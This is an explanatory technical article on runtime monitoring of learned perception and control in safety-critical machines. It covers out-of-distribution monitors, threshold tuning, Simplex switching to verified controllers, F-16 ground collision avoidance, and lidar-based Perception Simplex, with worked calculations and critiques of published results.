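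The results in the last column are less encouraging. A pilot or flight computer relies on accepted outputs being correct, but the three monitors reduced the probability that an accepted output is wrong only from 20.2% to 17.7%. They rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, only 1.5 percentage points fewer than the monitors caught. The box monitor was the most selective, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have, while the other two were barely better than random.

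That comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the network out of situations it wasn't designed for. How much the monitor limits use of the network also depends on how often those situations occur. An aircraft that stayed on the specified approach path would never trigger it, but about a fifth of the test images lay outside that path.

Together, the three monitors catch 9.7 points, slightly less than the 10.2 they would catch if each caught errors independently of the others. They do detect different errors, but no more so than unrelated monitors would. This weakens Dario and colleagues' argument that the combined gain is evidence that the monitors complement each other. The researchers themselves consider the loss of availability too great for use in safety-critical systems.

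### When rejecting everything looks perfectly safe

They then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not notice anything. The table shows some of the results for the OOD monitor, again as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
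|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, mild | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |

The residual hazard on noisy images is zero because the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images with mild noise and all of those with strong noise. Rejecting every image automatically would have produced practically the same score. The availability cost under strong noise is misleadingly low, at 18.4%, because the network produced few correct outputs on those images and the monitor rejected all of them.

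Whether such rejection is acceptable depends on the cause. Heavy noise may mean that the camera is broken, and the specification excluded fog from the start, even though the network still found the runway in 71% of the foggiest images. Dario and colleagues argue that corrupted images are rare enough to make these rejections tolerable. Frosted blur is more worrying because, at medium strength, it almost doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without any corruption.

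Under strong noise, the box monitor caught only 6% of the network's errors and rejected 46% of its correct outputs. A likely reason is that it examines the internal values for each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine if noise makes the network find no runway.

### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and developers must choose the threshold at which to reject an output. A stricter threshold prevents more of the remaining hazards but makes the system less available. Researchers commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of correct outputs on ordinary test data. At that threshold, a monitor checking 30 camera images a second would raise one or two false alarms every second.

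In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose a monitor's rejection threshold for 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor. They tested each combination against nine threats, including unknown objects, blur and adversarial attacks. They first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a standard average of recall (the share of errors caught) and precision (the share of rejections that concern real errors). In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a monitor that rejected every image.

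A monitor that rejects every image can still get a high F1 score if the model makes errors on most of the images used for tuning. If it makes errors on 80% of them, this monitor has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89. The geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted avoids this problem because it is zero for a monitor that accepts nothing.

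Dang and colleagues got the best thresholds by tuning on ordinary images together with examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other threats did not make up for missing examples of that one. When the threat was unknown, they got better results by tuning on ordinary images alone with the geometric mean. This casts doubt on many published scores, since researchers often tune and test a monitor on the same kind of threat. In service, a monitor's main job is to catch unexpected problems, and its threshold will probably fit those less well.

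### Why video frames are not independent trials

The scores described so far treat each image as a separate case, but a car or an aircraft receives a stream of similar images. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception, explains that rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car at random, so one bad measurement is little help in predicting the next. If the car's surface reflects badly, however, the problem recurs in every frame.

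Suppose a car will crash if its detector misses an object in 14 consecutive frames. If the detector had an independent 0.1 probability of missing the object in each frame, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector always misses one object in 1,000 because of its surface, the probability is at least 0.001, a hundred billion times higher.

Tracking software can draw the wrong conclusion for the same reason. In an example from *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), a tracker is 99.9% sure that an object exists, and the detector then misses it three times. If misses are independent and have a probability of 0.05, the tracker's confidence drops to

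(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

so it would probably give the object up. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, the second and third add little new evidence, and its confidence stays at 0.875.

False alarms can also reduce availability much more over a whole run than frame by frame. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles. Their monitor checked for low contrast and for detection boxes that appeared suddenly. Frame by frame, it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by only 6.5%. But any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. In 53 runs with various image disturbances, accidents occurred in 15% of runs without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced availability by 80%.

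A run lasted 220 frames. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only about one run in 80,000 would have none. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This filters out isolated false alarms but not those with a lasting cause, such as low sun, and it delays the response to real errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore recommends evaluating monitors within the complete system.

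Test results are also less certain when many of the images are similar. The 2,212 runway pictures show only 79 runways, about 28 pictures of each. If all the pictures were independent, the network's error rate of 20.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the network did equally well on every picture of the same runway, there would in effect be only 79 trials, and the margin would be about 9 points. The true margin is somewhere in between.

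### FAME, a rule that covers many frames

A monitor can check a rule about how the output should behave over time, instead of judging each image separately. Yang and Wang (2025) built such a system, FAME, described in *Taming Silent Failures*. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about changing quantities, and a program turns it into a small monitor. In the test, the rule covered any object the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. The network had to detect that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The check used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

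Yang and Wang tested the monitor with the detector YOLOv4 in the CARLA simulator. In 100 ordinary runs, it raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed to meet the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one failure, the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames because of low sun. In another, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The network kept detecting this pedestrian, so the study's "critical safety violations" include drops in confidence as well as missed pedestrians.

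The detection rate is high partly because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The rate is therefore evidence that the monitor implements its rule well, but not that the rule covers most dangerous mistakes. In both of the failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule did not apply. The rule also would not apply to a road worker whom the network never detected.

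The samples are also small. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, so at 95% confidence its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, even for this one network and rule in this simulator. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or one run in 28. Yang and Wang do not report the false alarm rate for the 69 difficult runs in which the network met the requirement, although rain, fog and glare are the conditions most likely to cause false alarms.

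## Switching from a learned controller to a simple verified one

The monitors described so far try to judge whether a model's output is correct, which is hard. When a learned component steers a machine directly, designers can instead check something easier, whether a simpler controller could still recover the machine if the command turned out to be bad. The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller run the machine while recovery is possible, and switches to a verified controller before it no longer is.

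### Two controllers and a switch

Simplex began as a way to replace control software in factories and weapons without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why majority voting among three computers hinders such upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

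They solved this by no longer requiring the redundant parts to agree. They call two systems analytically redundant if both meet the same basic requirements, even when their outputs differ. An oxygen mask and an aircraft's pressurised cabin are analytically redundant because either one keeps the passengers alive.

Simplex therefore has a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simple safe controller, and decision logic that selects which one drives the machine. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could insert any bug into the control program while it ran, and the rod stayed up.

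In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the decision logic rejects a command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it. It does not need to check whether the command is correct. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new at the time, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

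The safe controller can be much less capable than the learned controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For example, a delivery robot's learned controller might find a way through a crowd, while its safe controller can only stop.

### Which states the safe controller can recover

A machine's state is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that determines how it will move next. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the safe controller, starting from that state, can keep the machine within those limits from then on.

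Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and is 20 metres from a wall. Its state is recoverable up to a speed of √(2 × 8 × 20) = 17.9 m/s, or 64 km/h. At 80 km/h, its state is still admissible because it has not hit anything, but a crash is already inevitable. The decision logic must therefore act at the edge of the recoverable region.

Few machines have such a simple formula, so engineers usually estimate the region. One method is to find a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. The MIT textbook *Underactuated Robotics* requires V to be zero at the target state, positive at all other nearby states, and never increasing as the system moves. If V meets these conditions under the safe controller and starts below some value c, it stays below c. All states with V < c are then recoverable, provided they are also admissible.

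Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an example with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The safe controller applies an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, and the Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under this controller, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with V < 1 form an ellipse that lies within the limits, so the safe controller can recover from all of them.

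This ellipse covers about 69% of the admissible states, and some of the others are recoverable too. For example, an object at −0.9 that is moving back towards the centre at 0.9 will never break the limits, but its V is 1.7, so the decision logic would take control away from the learned controller unnecessarily. A Lyapunov estimate is safe because it leaves out such states, but this reduces performance.

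The other approach is to check each command by simulation while the machine runs:

1. The monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce one cycle later.
2. It simulates the safe controller from that state.
3. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as a standstill.
4. Otherwise, it applies the safe controller's command.

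This method adapts more easily to a changing environment, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. Reachability analysis accounts for this uncertainty by calculating the set of all states the machine could reach, instead of one path. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a car's safety controller takes over if this set touches an obstacle or any position another vehicle could reach.

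Reachability analysis has to enclose curved sets in simpler shapes, so it overestimates them, and the error grows with every step. The calculation may also take too long to finish within a control cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore does most of the computation in advance for a robot that follows a path. Analysing one safe controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop and gave a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature. While driving, the robot only has to combine the stored regions that match the path ahead. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

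### How delay shrinks the usable region

The machine keeps moving while the monitor measures, calculates and switches, so designers commonly shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the state can move in that time.

Suppose recovery is certain for states up to 1.0, and the state can move by at most 0.08 per cycle. Switching takes up to two cycles, one until the next measurement and one until the safe controller acts. In the worst case, the state moves by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 before the safe controller has any effect. Control must therefore pass over by

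1.0 − 0.16 = 0.84

If the monitor measures only every fourth cycle, switching takes up to five cycles and the limit falls to 0.60. The loss is greater when the state consists of several numbers. The pendulum's state has four (two angles and their rates of change). If the recoverable region is a four-dimensional ball with a radius of 1.0, shrinking the radius to 0.84 leaves 0.84⁴, or about half, of its volume:

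| Delay in cycles | Switch by | Usable share, one number | Usable share, four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 84% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 60% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 13 | – | 0% | 0% |

With a delay of 13 cycles, the learned controller could never run. A more thorough monitor can therefore be worse than a crude one if it takes longer to compute.

Designers can also enlarge the recoverable region by adding safe controllers. Jäger and colleagues used two, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one that returned the robot to its path sooner. In simulation, a stand-in for the learned controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a takeover when both safe controllers were available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was.

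### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command completely, even if a small change would have been enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one it received. If u_L is the learned controller's command, the filter applies the u that minimises

(u − u_L)², subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0

The condition, called a barrier constraint, becomes stricter as the state x approaches the edge of the safe region.

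In a simple case, x must not exceed 1 and the command u is the rate at which x changes. The designer could choose the constraint u ≤ 2(1 − x), which allows a rate of up to 1 at x = 0.5, 0.2 at x = 0.9, and 0 at x = 1. If the learned controller commands 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.2 at x = 0.9 but leaves it unchanged at x = 0.5.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters intervene more smoothly than a switch, which can jerk passengers and wear out actuators. Jäger and colleagues object that a filter can also produce rapid corrections, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region turn the constraint on and off. Both claims can be true, because a well-designed filter changes the command only slightly when the state changes slightly, but noisy measurements can make these small changes very frequent.

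The filter must also solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. This is fast if the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise, it is difficult to guarantee that the computer will finish in time, and conflicting constraints can leave no permitted command. Simplex avoids these problems because the safe controller always has a command ready.

A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safe one more weight as danger approaches. But the average of two sensible commands can be a bad one. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle into the post.

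### Handing control back

After the verified controller takes over, the simplest rule is to return control to the learned controller as soon as the state is back inside the switching limit. This can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. If the learned controller still has the fault that caused the takeover, it immediately drives the machine back outside the limit.

Designers prevent this by setting a stricter limit for returning control to the learned controller. In the example above, the safe controller could take over at 0.84 and keep control until the state falls to 0.50. The learned controller would then need at least five cycles to get back to 0.84. Jäger and colleagues tried three such limits on a simulated robot and found no systematic difference, probably because even the loosest was well inside the recoverable region.

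A separate limit slows the switching back and forth but does not fix the learned controller. Some systems therefore keep the safe controller in control until a person has checked what went wrong. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a system that retrains the neural network while the safe controller is in control, so that the network learns to avoid the kind of command that caused the takeover. The system then returns control to the network.

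The safety argument makes no assumptions about the learned controller, so retraining that controller does not affect the argument. Hobbs and colleagues note that, for the same reason, engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the controller.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems. In each, a single chip runs two isolated domains under a hypervisor. The neural network runs under Linux in one domain, and the safe controller and the monitor run in the other. Only the second domain can read the safety-critical sensors and drive the motors, so the network has to send its commands through it.

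The first system balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The learned controller is a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The safe controller is a linear formula, and an ellipsoid calculated with a Lyapunov function approximates its recoverable region. An instability index rises from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the distance from the balance point, 0.1 is about a third of the way to the edge.

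In the published test run, Nesti and colleagues pushed the pendulum hard, and the network's commands then drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pendulum back near the balance point before the network resumed control. The monitor also switches if the network's command arrives late.

Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The round trip from the safe domain through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so the slowest trip left a margin of 0.6%. A slightly slower network would miss some deadlines and trigger unnecessary takeovers.

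Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor checks only the current state, while the guarantee requires it to check the predicted next state. Without that prediction, one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The problem never occurred in their tests, which are good evidence that the arrangement works on this pendulum, but the mathematical guarantee does not strictly hold.

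The second system is a small rover that drives through a 20-metre course of corridors. Its network steers using three distances measured by lidar, and the safe domain uses the same distances to define three zones around the rover. If an obstacle enters the outer zone, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s. In the middle zone the limit is 1 m/s, so these two zones work more like a filter than a switch. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, the rover stops until a person allows it to continue.

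Nesti and colleagues tested the rover in several ways:

- They commanded it to drive at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed it down, and it stopped before hitting the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, raising its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more, and the zones repeatedly limited its speed, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

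Communication between the domains added negligible delay here, taking 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 measurements. All 3,000 measured control cycles finished within 100 milliseconds.

The side zones are weaker than the front one because Nesti and colleagues made them small to avoid false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still got through the corridor, but a safe controller should not rely on an assumption about the component it guards against.

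### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best operational evidence for this kind of switching comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. In this case, the unverified controller is the human pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

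The system continuously predicts where this one manoeuvre would take the aircraft and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If the path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system takes control until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose all its protection. To find out when a takeover counts as unnecessary, the developers had pilots dive towards the ground in 1995 and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery.

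Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. If these were independent trials under realistic conditions, the failure rate would be below 0.18% at 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 rescues and 13 pilots saved. Both pages are undated, so one count may be newer.

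These rescues show that a simple backup can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify. But the task is unusually favourable because the ground does not move, the map exists in advance, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere, none of which is true for a car in traffic.

### When the model, the switch or the measurements are wrong

Every calculation of a recoverable region relies on a model of how the machine moves. If the state in the worked example can really move by 0.12 per cycle instead of 0.08, switching at 0.84 lets it reach 1.08, where recovery is no longer certain.

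Jäger and colleagues injected faults such as reversed steering into a robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, the robot never strayed by more than 0.98 metres. The monitor needed to predict the state only one cycle ahead.

The real robot behaved differently, since the equations ignored wheel slip, delays in the motors and limits on acceleration. The table combines its test drives on circular paths with different safe controllers:

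| Prediction | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

With the one-cycle prediction that the proof required, more than half the takeovers came too late. Predicting 15 cycles ahead prevented late takeovers in these tests, but the safe controller then often took over earlier than necessary. The 15-cycle figure also comes from trial and error, not from a proof. There were no violations in 70 takeovers, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 4% at 95% confidence. All three violations at 10 cycles occurred when the robot used two safe controllers, which gave it a larger operating region but made takeovers less safe.

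In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track with a 12-cycle prediction. Over three runs, the safe controller took over three times, for about a second or less each time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Because a competent learned controller seldom needs the safe controller to take over, such runs provide little evidence of how well the takeover works.

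The switch must also work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) limits the guarantee to cases where the safe controller and the decision logic execute correctly. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt either component, and that both must always run on time. Isolation between domains helps meet both requirements, but if the whole chip loses power, the learned controller, the monitor and the safe controller all stop.

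Finally, the monitor needs an accurate estimate of the machine's state. If that estimate can be off by 0.05, the switching limit in the worked example drops from 0.84 to 0.79. Bad data can also make the safe controller dangerous. With a failed navigation sensor, Auto GCAS might roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system does not activate when it detects a failure in a subsystem it depends on.

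The pendulum's state is easy to measure because sensors on its joints report both angles 16,000 times a second. The path-following robot has a harder task, because it must estimate how sharply the path ahead bends. Averaging over many points can hide a sharp bend, while using only a few makes noise look like a bend. For a car, the state includes the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If a neural network supplies that distance and misses the pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as clear and leaves the learned controller in charge.

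## A verified safety channel for learned perception

A monitor that relies on a neural network to detect obstacles cannot react to an obstacle the network misses. If the network misses a truck parked across the lane, the monitor does not trigger the safe controller, even though the controller could stop the car in time.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that involved automated driving and had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Four crashes are a small sample, and the missed detections may not have been the only causes.

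Their remedy is a separate safety channel, in which a simple obstacle detector with no learned parts runs alongside the network. The car brakes if the detector finds something the car could hit that the network has missed.

### Detecting that something is there

A detector is easier to verify if it has less to do. To avoid hitting an object, a car needs the distance to the object's nearest point and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't need to know whether the object is a cyclist or a mattress, and the object's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. If the detector underestimates the distance, the car brakes too early, which is only a nuisance. Overestimates are dangerous, so they need a firm upper limit.

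The safety channel runs an existing geometric algorithm, Depth Clustering, on data from a spinning lidar that sends out a vertical fan of laser beams. The algorithm works upwards from the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays at 0°. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm marks an obstacle.

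*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) proves that this method always detects an upright surface that two neighbouring beams hit. The line from the last road point to the first point on the obstacle has some slope α between 0° and 90°. The line from there to the second point on the obstacle runs straight up the surface, so its slope is 90°. The two changes in slope, α and 90° − α, add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold.

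The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch two of them. If the beams are 0.3° apart, the gap between them is 21 cm at 40 metres, and anything upright and at least 42 cm tall is certain to catch two. In general, the proof guarantees detection if

y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. In the 0.3° example, k is 0.0105 and b is 0. The exact limit rises in steps because there are only so many beams, so the researchers draw a straight line above the steps. The algorithm may still detect obstacles that fall below this line, but without a guarantee.

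The guarantee has conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal. Fog, smoke, and very absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, about 17 cm at 75 metres for the lidar in the tests.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. On the test vehicle the lowest beam reached the road 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors.

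The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete algorithm then filters out noise and groups the remaining points into objects, and the researchers have not proved that these later steps never discard a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The algorithm adequately detected 7,402, leaving 163 apparent misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or in the wrong place. The other ten showed one vehicle in consecutive frames, which the algorithm had detected but split into two boxes. The researchers therefore counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but the people who judged the doubtful cases had also written the proof, and because the obstacles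 came from only 16 scenes, they amount to far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

### From detection range to speed

A guaranteed detection range sets a limit on speed, because the car must be able to stop within it. If the system needs L seconds to react and the car then brakes at a m/s², a car travelling at speed v covers vL before braking and v²/(2a) while braking. Setting the sum equal to the detection range D and solving for v gives

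v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With detection at 40 metres, braking at 6 m/s² and half a second of delay, aL is 3 and the highest safe speed is √(9 + 480) − 3 = 19.1 m/s, or 69 km/h. The car travels 9.6 metres before the brakes act and 30.4 metres while they do. The same formula shows what each quantity is worth:

| Detection range | Braking | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 69 km/h |
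| 40 m | 6 m/s² | 0 s | 79 km/h |
| 40 m | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 51 km/h |
| 20 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 30 km/h |

The 20-metre row applies if the 0.3° lidar must detect everything taller than 21 cm instead of 42 cm. The 10-metre row could represent a hazy day. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a lidar that reaches 100 metres in clear air would reach 10 metres in haze and one metre in dense fog. With a one-metre range, the car could go no faster than a brisk walk.

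The guaranteed range can be much shorter than the lidar's advertised range. The simulated lidar reached 100 metres, but its 32 beams were widely spaced. The calculated speed limit for detecting the rear of a saloon car was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), even with hard braking at 7.5 m/s². This corresponds to a detection range of only about 21 metres. The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the paper's own measurements show that detection and decision together could take up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

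Braking ability varies too. A designer can always assume the worst case, but the vehicle then moves more slowly than it usually needs to. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an air taxi landing vertically. Its worst-case deceleration is 1.34 m/s², allowing for wind, a full load and two failed engines, compared with an ideal value of 4.69 m/s². In the paper's design, the flight controller continuously estimates the available deceleration, and the safety channel uses the lowest recent estimate. In simulation, this reduced the time to land from a height of 100 metres by 34% without a collision.

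The drawback is that the guarantee can lapse when conditions suddenly get worse. If the car in the worked example reaches an icy stretch at 19.1 m/s and its braking drops from 6 to 3 m/s², it needs 70 metres to stop but can still detect obstacles only up to 40 metres away. The speed limit falls at once, but the car is not guaranteed to stop in time until it has slowed to the new limit.

### When the safety channel brakes

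In Perception Simplex, the safety channel compares its own list of obstacles with the network's. If the network's bounding boxes cover an obstacle, the safety channel leaves it to the network. If they do not, and the car could hit the obstacle before it can stop, the safety channel applies the brakes.

The safety channel protects against missed obstacles but not against bad decisions about detected ones. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety channel brakes if the network misses the deer, but releases the brakes as soon as the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, but the safety channel's detector cannot inform that decision because it cannot distinguish a deer from a lorry.

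The design was tested in 2,400 simulated runs in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the network's output. In another third, the car braked from the first moment, which is the best any safety system could do. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the safety channel had the same outcomes as immediate braking. Above that speed, it had more collisions, as the formula predicts.

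### Asking the planner to try again

A car that makes an emergency stop for every obstacle its network misses is safe but may make little progress. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) aims to reduce these stops by letting the two channels send information to each other.

One link runs from the safety channel to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed:

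1. The planner proposes an action, such as continuing in the lane.
2. The safety channel checks the proposal. If it meets the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
3. If it does not, the safety channel sends the planner the constraints it broke, for example the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new proposal.
4. The safety channel checks the new proposal and brakes if that one fails too.

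The safety proof takes a few lines. The car always carries out the first proposal, the second proposal or the braking command, and it carries out a proposal only if it passes the check. The proof assumes that braking is safe and that the check never approves an unsafe action.

This covers one decision at a time. For a whole journey, the constraints must also ensure that every approved action leaves the car able to stop. The second attempt also takes time, which the safety channel must count as part of the delay. If replanning adds 0.1 seconds in the worked example, the highest safe speed drops from 19.1 to 18.6 m/s.

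### Which learned outputs the safety channel may use

The other link is more controversial because it feeds learned outputs into the safety channel, which Bansal and colleagues say certification standards forbid. They want to use the position of the lane markings. The detector in Perception Simplex cannot tell whether a parked van is in the car's own lane or the next one, so the safety channel may brake in either case. With lane information, the channel brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything beyond the neighbouring lanes.

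To find out which learned outputs are admissible, Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph. Each function is a node, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first and may inherit its faults. They then sort the functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector.

An independent function has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. Lane detection is their example. Let p_L be the probability that a lane error makes the car's final command unsafe, p_O the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and p_S the probability that a lane error misleads the safety channel. The table gives the probability of an unsafe command for each combination of errors, with example values p_L = 0.2, p_O = 0.8 and p_S = 0.5:

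| Wrong output | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes only | p_L = 0.20 | p_L = 0.20 | p_L = 0.20 |
| Obstacles only | p_O = 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | p_L + p_O − p_L p_O = 0.84 | p_L = 0.20 | p_L + p_O p_S − p_L p_O p_S = 0.52 |

Perception Simplex guarantees safety only when the sole fault is in obstacle detection. The entry for this case is still zero in Synergistic Simplex, so the new design preserves this guarantee. The zeros depend on the assumption that the safety channel never fails within its limits.

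The disadvantage appears in the last row, where both outputs are wrong. A lane error can make the safety channel place the missed obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and point out that neither design guarantees anything in this case, but the size of the added risk depends on the probabilities. In this example, it more than doubles the risk. If every lane error misled the safety channel (p_S = 1), the channel would not help at all in this case.

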